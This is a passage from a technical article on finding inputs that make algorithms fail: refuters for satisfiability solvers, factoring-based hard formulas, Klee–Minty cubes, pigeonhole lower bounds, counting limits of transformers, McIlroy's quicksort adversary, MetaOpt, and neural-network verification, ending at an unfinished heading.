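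Suppose B gives its majority answer to the three formulas in 70%, 90% and 100% of runs, and exactly one of the majority answers is wrong. The error probabilities are then:

| Formula with the wrong majority answer | Equal chances | Vereshchagin's weights |
|---|---|---|
| First (70%) | 27% | 39% |
| Second (90%) | 40% | 39% |
| Third (100%) | 47% | 39% |

The refuter doesn't identify which answer is wrong, so only the lowest figure in each column is guaranteed. Solvers that toss a coin limit any such guarantee to 1/2, and Vereshchagin left open whether the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 can be closed.

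### A hard distribution for each solver

Picking one of the refuter's formulas at random defines a distribution of inputs. Gutfreund and colleagues therefore turn a worst-case failure into a substantial error rate, at infinitely many input lengths. But the distribution depends on the solver, because the formulas come from that solver's own computation. A different solver might get all of them right.

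They distinguish two claims:

- For every efficient solver, there is an efficiently sampled distribution on which it often errs.
- There is an efficiently sampled distribution on which every efficient solver often errs.

They prove the first claim, assuming that satisfiability is hard in the worst case. This result rules out a world they call Super-Heuristica, in which satisfiability is hard in the worst case but a single method works well on every distribution that can be sampled efficiently. Their paper leaves the second claim open. The second claim is the one that matters for cryptography, because someone who makes an encryption key has to choose it without knowing what program an attacker will run.

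Their method cannot easily prove the second claim because the refuter runs the solver, so it needs more time than the solver. If the distribution is fixed first, a solver may have more time than the program that samples from it.

A single distribution can work against all efficient solvers if the sampling program is allowed slightly more than polynomial time. The program picks another program at random from the start of a standard list of all programs, runs it, and uses its output as the formula. The portion of the list it picks from grows slowly with the length n, so for each solver it eventually includes a program that generates formulas hard for that solver. Every efficient solver errs with probability at least 1/s(n) at infinitely many lengths. The function s(n) can grow as slowly as one likes, but it must grow, so the guaranteed error rate shrinks towards zero.

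### Formulas made from factoring

Another way to make hard formulas, which doesn't involve any particular solver, is to encode factoring as satisfiability. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product appears to be hard. In *Hard Instance Generation for SAT*, Horie and Watanabe (1997) design a circuit that checks whether two numbers multiply to a given number, then convert the circuit into a formula. Any assignment that satisfies the formula reveals the two primes, so finding one is at least as hard as factoring the number.

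To keep the formulas small, the circuit compares remainders after division by several smaller numbers, which avoids one long multiplication. A product of two 50-bit primes gives a formula with about 5,600 variables, compared with 7,600 for a straightforward conversion. For two 256-bit primes, the formula has 63,000 variables, compared with 197,000.

Whoever chose the primes knows a satisfying assignment, so they can easily confirm that a solver has failed to find one. But these formulas are all satisfiable, so a yes/no solver that always outputs "yes" gets them all right. Testing yes/no answers therefore also requires unsatisfiable formulas. Horie and Watanabe suggest making a formula with exactly one solution and then adding a condition that excludes it.

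People believe these formulas are hard for every known solver when the primes are large enough, but this belief rests on experience with factoring. Nobody has shown that factoring is as hard as satisfiability, so factoring could be easy even if P ≠ NP. The size that counts as "large enough" has also grown. In 1997 Horie and Watanabe described factoring a product of two 256-bit primes, which has about 512 bits, as widely believed to be intractable. Eric Lu has since factored an 862-bit product of two primes, according to Cook's *New RSA number factored*.

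Recent news adds to the uncertainty. On 2 December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* that no AI company had publicly announced a way to crack current public-key standards such as RSA, which relies on factoring being hard.

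### Refuters that cannot check their own output

The three-formula refuter sometimes gives conclusive evidence. If B accepts a formula but rejects both versions with the next variable filled in, anyone can see that one of the answers is wrong. If S recovers a formula x that B wrongly rejects, it also recovers an assignment that satisfies x. But if B rejects Φₙ, the refuter may have no quick way to tell whether that answer is wrong. It is wrong exactly when S misses a satisfiable formula of length n.

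Gutfreund and colleagues therefore ask for a "dream-breaker", a procedure that prints a formula the solver fails on together with an assignment that satisfies it. They note that dream-breakers exist if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The tester picks a random input, computes the output and asks the solver to find an input that produces it. Formulas that encode factoring problems work this way. Gutfreund and colleagues left open whether worst-case hardness alone was enough. Vereshchagin reports a later result that it is, at least for solvers that search for an assignment. For each such solver, there is a procedure that works at infinitely many lengths. At those lengths, it almost always prints a satisfiable formula and an assignment that satisfies it, and the solver fails to find a satisfying assignment at least two-thirds of the time.

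Chen and colleagues show that some refuters work on problems where the correct answer is unlikely to have a short proof. One such problem is deciding whether formulas with "for every" and "there is" are true, such as "for every p there is a q such that p and q differ". Setting the first variable to true or false gives two shorter formulas, whose answers determine the answer to the original. The refuter looks for the shortest formula on which the solver's answer conflicts with its own answers to shorter ones. The solver must be right about everything shorter, so it is wrong about this formula. The refuter uses the solver for this search, and if the solver's answers misdirect the search, they also expose an error. This works if P ≠ PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. But there is probably no quick way to confirm the correct answer to the formula the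 refuter prints. Chen and colleagues call this "very counterintuitive".

Given enough time, a tester can always compute the correct answer to a formula that a refuter outputs. In practice, this may take too long, so the tester may have a proof that the solver errs on one of the formulas but be unable to tell which.

### Which impossibility proofs give a refuter

Chen and colleagues find that, roughly, refuters are easier to find where it is harder to prove that solvers fail. For most of the major conjectures about polynomial-time algorithms, including P ≠ NP and P ≠ PSPACE, any proof would automatically give refuters for the hardest problems in the larger class. This holds however the proof works, because the refuter relies only on the fact that every solver errs.

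By contrast, building sufficiently simple refuters for some basic, long-established results would require a breakthrough. Suppose an algorithm has to decide whether most of the bits in a long string are 1, when the proportion differs from one half by at least ε. It can look at randomly chosen bits and needs roughly 1/ε² of them, so an algorithm that looks at far fewer must fail on some strings. Chen and colleagues prove that if a sufficiently simple refuter could print such strings for each of these algorithms, P ≠ NP would follow.

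A string printed by a simple refuter has a pattern. If P = NP, an algorithm could find a short description of the string after looking at relatively few bits, and use it to estimate the proportion of 1s. The algorithm would then succeed on every string that such a refuter could print, even though it failed on others. Similar results hold for algorithms that read their input once with little memory.

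For some problems, efficient refuters do not exist, even for solvers that are wrong on most inputs. One example is deciding whether a string is incompressible, meaning roughly that no fast program much shorter than the string prints it. More than half of all strings are incompressible under Chen and colleagues' definition, so a solver that always answers "no" is usually wrong. But no deterministic polynomial-time refuter can keep printing longer and longer strings that this solver gets wrong. The refuter, together with the requested length, would be a short, fast program for each string it printed, so the string would be compressible.

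### Why adding corrections does not end the process

The refuter also works on a solver that a developer has patched. Suppose the developer builds a table of correct answers to the formulas the refuter printed, and the new solver, B₁, checks this table before running B. If P ≠ NP, B₁ still makes errors, as it would with any finite table, and the refuter can use B₁'s description, including the table, to construct a new Φₙ about B₁.

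Building the refuter into the solver does not help either. A solver that runs the refuter for B before each answer is a new algorithm with a longer running time, and it needs its own refuter. If B takes n² steps, the bound on its refuter's running time is n^(4d). Even if d were 1, repeating this three times would raise the exponent from 2 to 4, then 16, then 256. All of these solvers still run in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, they all make errors.

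A table of corrections could also grow for years without making any difference to users, if the refuter's formulas never come up in practice.

### How long the formula would be for a neural network

A neural network with fixed weights and a limit on its output has a description and a bounded running time, so in principle someone could write Φₙ for it. A rough estimate of the formula's length follows.

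Suppose a language model uses 100 billion weights to process each token, a piece of text a few characters long. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, which together might take 1,000 logic gates. Processing one token then takes about 10¹⁴ gates. If x is 1,000 tokens long, processing it takes about 10¹⁷ gates, and if x has 100 variables, S may have to query the model about 200 times. The total is about 2 × 10¹⁹ gates.

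Horie and Watanabe's conversion produces about one variable and one clause per gate. A formula with N variables and a similar number of clauses takes roughly N log₂ N bits to write down (Braulov, Chukhin and colleagues, 2026, *Complexity of the Graph Homomorphism Problem w.r.t. Degeneracy*), which is about 10²¹ bits for Φₙ. A model with a million-token limit, at about 32 bits per token, can read about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so the formula would be tens of trillions of times too long.

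The estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more without changing the conclusion, because Φₙ has to contain the model's weights in some form. At 16 bits each, the weights alone are about 50,000 times longer than the longest input the model can read.

The lemma assumes that the solver accepts formulas of any length, but this model doesn't. If the task includes formulas of every length, the model fails on those too long for it to read, and no refuter is needed to show this. If the task includes only formulas short enough for the model to read, there are finitely many of them, and the lemma does not guarantee that the model gets any of them wrong.

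## Inputs that exploit a limit shared by a whole family of systems

A refuter works on one solver at a time, but some inputs are hard for a whole family of systems because every member relies on the same kind of step. Two classical examples come from optimisation and logic. Researchers have since looked for similar limits in transformers, the networks behind most large language models.

In the classical examples, the method fails by running out of time, never by giving a wrong answer, so these inputs count as failures only if the test has a time limit. A method that needs 10^60 steps would exceed any realistic limit.

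### The simplex method and the Klee–Minty cubes

A linear program is the problem of finding the largest value of a weighted sum of variables, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those variables. A factory might use one to decide how much of each product to make from limited materials. The allowed points form a solid with flat faces, and if there is a best value, some corner attains it. The *simplex method* starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. If several edges lead to improvement, a *pivot rule* determines which one to follow. George Dantzig's original rule is to increase the variable that adds the most to the sum per unit of increase.

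In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty found linear programs with n variables on which the simplex method takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps if it uses Dantzig's rule, which increases the variable that raises the objective fastest. The allowed region is a distorted cube, and the method visits every corner. *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method* (2011) gives a simple variant. With two variables, it maximises x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 1 and 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 3. The corners are (0,0), (1,0), (1,1) and (0,3), where the sum is 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. At (0,0), both variables raise the sum equally fast. If the rule breaks ties in favour of x₁, the method visits all four corners in that order, although increasing x₂ first would have reached the best corner in one step.

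With 200 variables, Dantzig's rule would need more than 10^60 steps. *A double-pivot degenerate-robust simplex algorithm for linear programming* (2021) reports solving problems of this size with a different version of the simplex method. A rule that picks an improving edge at random needs only about n² steps on average, according to *Estimating the number of nodes and paths in a DAG* (2026). *U-Examples* (2026) points out that even Dantzig's rule takes just 2n − 1 steps on one standard version of the cube if someone first rescales each constraint. Like changing units from metres to centimetres, rescaling leaves the problem the same.

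The cubes are therefore hard for a particular rule and a particular way of writing the numbers, but *Is Zadeh's Least-Entered Pivot Rule Exponential?* (2025) lists similar constructions for several other rules. According to *U-Examples*, all the classical constructions tilt the faces of a cube so that a rising path passes through every corner, then scale the cube so that the chosen rule follows that path.

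### Why the simplex method is usually fast

The simplex method is much faster in practice than these examples suggest. In 2001, Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced *smoothed analysis* to explain the gap. As Aaronson, in *The converse of smoothed analysis*, describes it, the analysis starts with a worst-case instance and then adds random noise. If T(x) is the number of steps on input x, g is random noise and σ sets its size, the smoothed cost is

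max over x of the average of T(x + σg)

An opponent may choose any input x but can't control the random noise, of standard deviation σ, that is added to it. Spielman and Teng proved that, for one version of the simplex method, the expected running time then grows only polynomially with the size of the linear program and with 1/σ, so small random changes to any bad input almost always remove the exponential running time.

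Their first bound, proportional to σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶ for d variables and n constraints, was far too large to predict real running times. Ignoring constant factors, it is about 10^428 steps for 100 variables, 1,000 constraints and σ = 0.01. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) proves a bound for another version of the simplex method of about 90 million steps for the same values, also ignoring constant factors. It also proves that the number of steps cannot depend much less on σ for any simplex method.

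Smoothed analysis is a good reply to worst-case examples when the numbers in a linear program come from measurements, which contain noise. It offers no protection against someone who can submit the exact numbers of a Klee–Minty cube, unless the solver adds its own noise and the user can accept a solution to a slightly different problem.

### Pigeonhole formulas

A *pigeonhole formula* encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. It has one variable for each pigeon-hole pair, which is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to sit in some hole, and one clause for each hole and pair of pigeons prevents both from sitting there. Three pigeons and two holes give 9 clauses, while 101 pigeons and 100 holes give about 505,000. The formula is unsatisfiable, which is easy to see for anyone who knows what the variables stand for.

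*Resolution* is a way of proving that a formula is unsatisfiable, using a single rule: from "A or p" and "B or not p", derive "A or B". The proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for the pigeonhole formula is exponentially long in n. According to *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds*, Haken's result shows that the obvious proof, of length about 2ⁿ, is almost the best possible.

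Haken's bound limits a large family of programs. When a typical satisfiability solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, the record of its search amounts to a resolution proof. Trying the variables in a better order cannot shorten the proof below the bound, and a faster computer only lets the solver handle slightly larger n. The tester needs no description of the solver and already knows the correct answer. But the bound does not apply to solvers that can reason in other ways, for example by counting the pigeons and the holes.

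Adding pigeons does not always make the pigeonhole formula harder. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) describes Buss and Pitassi's result that the formula has shorter resolution proofs when there are enough extra pigeons. Random changes don't help either, because deleting any one clause from the original formula makes it satisfiable, which changes the correct answer.

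Resolution that can also reason about whether sums are odd or even is a stronger method, but it has a similar limit. Braun (2026) proved this in *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, with substantial help from Claude and GPT models. The proof uses a variant of the pigeonhole formulas in which each pigeon's hole is a binary number. The smallest case the theorem covers has about 4.3 billion holes and requires a proof of more than 10^55 lines, so the theorem gives no guarantee for formulas of a practical size.

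### Two sequences that a transformer cannot tell apart

A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called *attention* adds to each token's list a weighted average of information from that token and the earlier ones, with positive weights that sum to 1. The model chooses the next token using only the *final state*, which is the last token's list after the last layer.

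Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, argue that this design makes some counting errors unavoidable:

1. Take a long sequence and a second one that repeats its last token once more, such as 100 ones and 101 ones.
2. In a long sequence, each token has only a small effect on a weighted average. The extra token therefore changes the average very little, and the change shrinks towards zero as the sequences grow.
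3. The last token is the same in both sequences, so attention adds two nearly equal averages to the same list. The results are nearly equal, and this remains true in every later layer.
4. Computers store numbers with limited precision. Once the difference is too small to record, the two final states are identical, and the model gives both sequences the same answer.
5. The correct counts differ by one, so at least one answer is wrong.

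Barbero and colleagues call the convergence of the two states *representational collapse*. It can happen quickly. For example, if every token has equal weight, the average of a zero followed by 99 ones is 0.99, and adding another 1 raises it to about 0.9901. In the 16-bit format bf16, which many language models use, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, and both averages round to the same value.

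The theorem assumes that the numbers in the model stay within bounds and that the effect of a token's position fades with distance. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption may fail for rotary position encoding, a common way to give transformers information about word order. They leave an exact treatment to later work. In simulations with untrained networks, the states converged under several other ways of encoding position. Step 4 needs more care than their short proof gives it, because two very close numbers can still round to different values if they lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

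The theorem also compares the states just after the model has read the sequence. Barbero and colleagues say that written reasoning does not remove the limit, but the theorem requires the two inputs to end in a repeated token, and they no longer do once the model has written something.

### Do models really fail at counting for this reason?

Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to add up a row of ones, count ones in two kinds of digit sequence, and count a word in a sentence. Its accuracy fell quickly as the inputs grew, with or without step-by-step reasoning. When they asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, Gemini began to wrongly answer "one" once the row was about 300 digits long. A hint to check carefully helped a lot.

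They then measured the final states inside a smaller open model, Gemma 7B, for two rows of ones, one a digit longer than the other. At about 50 digits, the gap between the states was close to the limit of the machine's precision. When they asked the model to copy a row of ones, putting a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

These measurements support the idea of collapse, but Gemini's errors only partly fit it. Its most common answer in the counting tests was 100, often for sequences of quite different lengths. Collapse explains why a model might confuse 100 ones with 101, but not why it would answer 100 for a much longer row.

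Other counting errors occur when a model has the correct count but fails to use it. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Three always gave the same wrong number. A linear formula could still recover the correct count from the numbers inside these models, even where the wrong answer was forming. A block about 85–93% of the way through the network was replacing the count with the wrong number, and switching off this block changed the answer.

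Newer models can count further but still lose track. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items and measured the longest row each could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and beyond that its accuracy collapsed within a narrow range of lengths. Among 77 models tested with and without reasoning, the median change in this limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens.

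Dai and Fan also found that one model could count up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. They note that no theory predicts or rules out correct counting at any particular length. The collapse theorem guarantees an error at some length but does not specify which, so it could not have predicted these figures.

### The proof that different prompts give different states

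Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, appear to prove the opposite. They prove that a transformer's final state is almost always an *injective* function of the prompt, meaning a function that gives different outputs for different inputs.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has probability 0 of being chosen at random. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. Random starting weights therefore separate them with probability 1, and training by gradient descent preserves this. A model with a length limit has only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all of them at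 once.

They also looked for collisions, which are pairs of prompts whose final states are within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They found none among about 5 billion pairs of prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text. For two models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each, which gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions. Storing the weights of several models in only 4 or 8 bits each did not produce any either.

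The two theorems are compatible. In the example with equal weights, the gap between the averages for n and n + 1 tokens is 1/(n(n + 1)). This gap is never zero, which is consistent with Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, but as n grows it becomes too small for a computer to store. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that rounding can create collisions.

The experiments do not settle the matter for real machines, because they used ordinary text and code, while the collapse theorem is about long runs of one token. Some collisions, in which different prompts produce the same final state, must exist. Suppose a model's final state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible final states. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two of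 these prompts share a final state. This argument doesn't identify them, and they may be meaningless strings that nobody would type.

The model may give the same answer to two prompts even when their final states differ. Venkatesh's models, for example, contained the correct count but still gave the wrong number.

### How many outputs a model can produce

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, count outputs in a similar way. They let the prompt be any m lists of d numbers, including lists that match no real text. If the numbers lie between −r and r and the model cannot distinguish values closer than ε, there are at most

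(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

prompts that it can tell apart. A model that always picks the likeliest next token gives one output for each. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ possible outputs of length n, which eventually exceeds the number of prompts. Beyond that length, the share of outputs that some prompt can produce falls exponentially.

To test this, they froze small open models and searched for one to five lists of numbers that would make each model print a chosen passage exactly. The length of the longest passage the models could usually reproduce grew in proportion to the number of lists, as predicted. The tightest version of the bound was about 5 to 11 times higher than these lengths.

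Every deterministic program is limited in which texts it can produce from ordinary text prompts. There are only V^m prompts of m tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, so a program can give at most V^m different outputs to them. It cannot produce most longer texts because the prompts are too short to specify them. This limit cannot explain why models make mistakes when copying, since a request to copy a text includes the whole text.

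A second theorem by Meyer and colleagues covers prompts of any length but needs a stronger assumption about precision. It proves that the total number of outputs is finite. They use it to explain why models they trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens fail abruptly on longer ones, but those failures are more likely to come from training only on short strings. The bound is far too large to explain them. With d = 1,000, it would start to exclude outputs at around 10^300 tokens, even if the precision were so coarse that 4r/ε was only 1.

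### Limits on what a transformer can compute

Other proofs concern which tasks a single transformer can perform on inputs of every length. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) gives an exact answer for transformers with fixed precision and no information about position. These can recognise only patterns that a simple machine can check without returning to a state it has left. They can check that a, b and c occur in that order, but not whether the number of 1s is even, because the machine would have to keep switching between "even" and "odd". In experiments, trained transformers handled longer strings perfectly for every pattern inside this limit and made errors on every pattern outside it.

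Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove limits that hold even if the model may write out its reasoning. One concerns confidence, meaning how far the score of the chosen token exceeds the score of the runner-up. Suppose a model must always have a margin of at least c. Take two long sums that differ in one digit and have different answers. The model's outputs must diverge at some token, and up to that point it has written the same text for both. To diverge, its scores must favour one token by c for the first sum and a different token by c for the second. But changing one digit in an input of length n changes the scores of a model with L layers by at most

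C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends on the model. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so for long enough sums the model cannot keep its margin and get both right.

"Long enough" can be extremely long. For a model with 32 layers, the fraction multiplying C does not fall below 1 until n is about 10^68. The proof also assumes infinite precision, and Qiao and colleagues state in an appendix that the result does not carry over to finite precision. Rounding can turn a small difference in scores into a large one. The theorem therefore does not apply to any model in use.

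Their theorem for finite precision is closer to practice. It shows that no fixed transformer can get every input right on a task where repeating part of the input always changes the answer, as in 1 + 1 + 1 + …. Rounding makes the position information repeat and reduces small attention weights to zero, so after enough repetitions, another one no longer changes the model's output. But the theorem allows inputs of any length, while deployed models have a length limit. Earlier constructions give transformers that perform these computations within such a limit.

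The assumptions of these results compare with deployed models as follows:

| Result | Precision | Input length | Written reasoning | Do deployed models fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse (Barbero and colleagues) | Limited | Long enough, with no figure given | Not covered by the proof | Partly; the assumption about position may fail |
| Injectivity (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Exact | Up to a fixed limit | Not relevant | No, because they round |
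| Reachable outputs (Meyer and colleagues, first theorem) | Limited | A fixed prompt length | Counts as output | Roughly, if they always pick the likeliest token |
| Recognisable patterns (Li and Cotterell) | Limited | Any | No | No, because most use position information |
| Confidence (Qiao and colleagues) | Exact | Any | Yes | No, because they round |
| Repeated input (Qiao and colleagues) | Limited | Any | Yes | No, because their inputs have a length limit |

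The limits in the table don't cover models that can use tools. Qiao and colleagues prove that a transformer with an external memory and a few simple tools can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and memory. They also tested three models on sums with up to 30 operations. On the longest sums, the models scored 18 to 35 percentage points higher when they worked one operation at a time and stored each result in memory than when they answered in one go. The comparison favours the step-by-step method because it allowed up to 512 tokens per call, while the single answer was limited to 1,024 tokens in total.

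A model that can run code can count the ones in a file with a one-line program, provided the program reads the file directly. If the model has to copy the sequence into the program first, it may copy it incorrectly. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy such sequences into a tool call, and both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

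## Searching for a failing input and checking it

A tester can use a computer to search for a failing input without having proof that the system fails. The search needs a set of allowed inputs, a measure of how badly the system does on each, and a checker that can confirm a suspected failure. If the checker is reliable, the search can use guesswork, shortcuts or an error-prone language model, because a wrong suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it.

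### An opponent that chooses the values late

Quicksort is a common method for sorting a list. It picks one item, the *pivot*, compares every other item with it, puts the smaller items on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side in the same way. If the pivots usually fall near the middle, sorting a list of n items takes roughly n log₂ n comparisons. If each pivot is the smallest or largest item left, it takes about n²/2. The result is still correct but takes longer to compute, as with the simplex method on Klee–Minty cubes.

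McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, describes a program that makes nearly any version of quicksort slow. A general-purpose sorting routine never looks at the items themselves. It calls a separate function to find out which of two items is smaller, and McIlroy's program takes the place of that function. At first no item has a value. The program assigns values during the sort, using these rules:

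- If neither item has a value, one of them gets the lowest unused value. The program prefers the item that most recently came out of a comparison still without a value (at the start, the first item in the list). If that item isn't one of the two, the second of the pair gets the value.
- An item with a value counts as smaller than an item without one.
- Two items with values compare in the ordinary way.

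Suppose the list has five items, A to E, and this version of quicksort always uses the first item as the pivot:

| Items compared | Value assigned | Smaller item |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A = 0 | A |
| A and C, A and D, A and E | none | A each time |
| B and C | C = 1 | C |
| B and D | B = 2 | B |
| B and E | none | B |
| D and E | E = 3 | E |

D gets the remaining value, 4, so the list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 3. Sorting it took 8 comparisons, but it would have taken only 6 with well-placed pivots. Anyone can check this by running the same routine on the finished list and counting the comparisons.

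The preference in the first rule is a guess at which item is the pivot. The pivot takes part in every comparison of a round, so it soon gets a low value, and nearly all the items without values then end up on the larger side. In the example, each round after the first removes only two items. On long lists, the total number of comparisons grows as n²/4. For 4,096 items, that is about 4.2 million comparisons, compared with about 49,000 for n log₂ n.

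McIlroy measured almost exactly n²/4 comparisons on two commercial versions of quicksort. One of them looked at three items and used the middle value as the pivot. This standard precaution made no difference, because the adversary gave low values to two of the three. A version that examined more items before choosing a pivot reduced the count to 0.088n². The adversary is specific to quicksort. Against insertion sort, a simpler method, it produced the easiest possible list, which took n − 1 comparisons.

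Choosing the pivot at random does not help, because the adversary assigns the values after the choice. OpenBSD's test file *antiqsort.c* reports about 8.4 million comparisons for random pivots on 4,096 items. But the finished list is bad only for the run that produced it, since a second run would draw new pivots and almost certainly sort the same list quickly. If the routine uses no randomness, anyone can reuse the list as a counterexample to any claim that the routine is fast.

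OpenBSD also lists 151,580 comparisons for introsort and 48,233 for heapsort. Introsort begins as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the splits stay lopsided for too long. Heapsort needs at most a small multiple of n log₂ n comparisons on any list, so the adversary can slow introsort down but cannot make its count grow as n². Because this limit applies to every list, the repair will also work against adversarial lists found later.

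### Searching for the largest gap

Computer networks and data centres often rely on heuristics, which are fast methods that usually give good but not optimal solutions. Namyar, Arzani and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization*, built a system called MetaOpt that searches for inputs on which a heuristic does badly. If H(I) is the heuristic's performance on input I and H′(I) is the best possible performance, MetaOpt looks for the allowed input that maximises

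H′(I) − H(I)

Demand pinning is a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route traffic on its wide-area network. It sends every small demand along the shortest path and optimises the routes of only the larger ones. Suppose links of capacity 100 connect points 1, 2 and 3 in a row, and a longer route from 1 to 3 has capacity 50. Customers want to send 100 units from 1 to 2, 100 from 2 to 3, and 50 from 1 to 3. If 50 counts as small, the heuristic sends those 50 units through point 2. That leaves room for only 50 units of each larger demand, so the network carries 150 units. If the small demand took the longer route, the network could carry all 250.

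The optimisation has several levels because the search for a bad input contains two other optimisation problems, the heuristic's and the ideal one. Standard solvers do not accept problems nested in this way. MetaOpt therefore replaces the heuristic's problem with a set of equations and inequalities that only its real solution satisfies. Without these constraints, the solver would minimise the heuristic's performance by choosing routes that carry nothing. The ideal problem does not need to be replaced, because the solver already maximises H′.

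For large networks, MetaOpt limits each demand to a few possible values and searches one part of the network at a time, so it may miss the worst input. But any gap it finds is real, because a tester can compute both routings for that input and compare them.

On a network with 197 nodes, Namyar and colleagues found demands for which pinning fell short of the best routing by 33.9% of the network's total capacity. Because real traffic is mostly local, they also ran a search limited to inputs whose large demands were between nearby points. The gap was still 33.4%. On a network with eight nodes, it was 2.3%. None of these figures measures how often such traffic occurs.

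The allowed inputs mattered more in another test, on packing items into as few bins as possible. A common heuristic takes the items from largest to smallest and puts each one in the first bin with enough room. MetaOpt found a set of items that fits into six bins but that the heuristic packs into eight, an example that had taken theorists decades to find. When MetaOpt could use at most 20 items, with sizes in steps of 0.05, the heuristic used seven bins in the worst case it found.

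When the items had two dimensions, such as memory and processor time, MetaOpt found inputs at every problem size tried that made a version of the heuristic use twice as many bins as necessary. Namyar and colleagues saw a pattern in these inputs and used it to prove that such an input exists for every optimal number of bins greater than one.

They also compared two heuristics for sending urgent data packets first. On one input, the first heuristic made 6 ordering errors and the second made 37. On another, the first made 24 and the second made 11. An input on which one heuristic does badly is therefore no reason to switch to the other.

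The bad inputs for demand pinning also followed a pattern of many small demands between distant points. Pinning a small demand only if its path is short reduced the gap by a factor of 12.5 in one setting. Another repair ran demand pinning alongside a heuristic that divides the traffic into random groups, and kept the better result. This reduced the gap by only 6%, because MetaOpt found traffic that was bad for both methods, even though they had seemed to fail on different inputs.

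### A proof or a counterexample

A failing input may exist even if a search doesn't find one. Given enough time, a *complete verifier* for neural networks either proves that a network behaves as required on every input in a chosen region or finds an input in that region on which it fails.

Take a network with one input, x, and two neurons, which compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Its output is

y = 1 − max(x, 0) − max(−x, 0)

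and the requirement is that y stays positive for every x from −0.8 to 0.8. A quick method bounds each neuron separately. Both neurons lie between 0 and 0.8, so y is at least 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6. This proves nothing, because the bound allows for both neurons reaching 0.8 together, and no x makes that happen.

The verifier then splits the region at x = 0. For positive x, the second neuron is 0 and y = 1 − x, which is at least 0.2. The same reasoning applies to negative x, so the requirement holds throughout the region. If the region runs from −1.2 to 1.2 instead, the same split shows that y falls to −0.2 at x = 1.2. Running the network on 1.2 confirms the counterexample.

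Each neuron that can be either zero or positive within the region may double the number of cases, so 300 such neurons could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. Practical verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating tighter bounds and splitting into cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that, for networks of neurons like these, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within a given distance of x gets a different answer from x. The problem is as hard as satisfiability because such a network can compute any logical formula, and changing its answer can then require an assignment that satisfies the formula. Proving that no nearby input changes the answer is coNP-complete, or as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

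Finding one failure is easier than ruling out all of them because a failure is easier to verify than its absence. Running the network once confirms a counterexample, however the tester found it. There is no known form of evidence that rules out every counterexample and is always quick to check, just as there is none for unsatisfiable formulas. A search can also stop at the first failure, while a proof has to cover the whole region. Finding failures is no easier for an algorithm that must always decide correctly whether one exists, because its answer also settles whether the region is free of failures.

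Making a network robust appears to be harder still. Marro and Lombardi show that the problem of finding weights for which no nearby input changes the answer, even around a single x, belongs to a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP. They suggest this is one reason new attacks keep defeating defences. It is only a partial explanation, because the theorem concerns the worst case and the proof uses networks unlike those that ordinary training produces.

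When seven standard attacks were run on small image classifiers, the closest error that any of them found was on average only 2–5% farther away than the true nearest error. For networks of that size, a failed attack is fairly good evidence, but not proof, that no error is nearby.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

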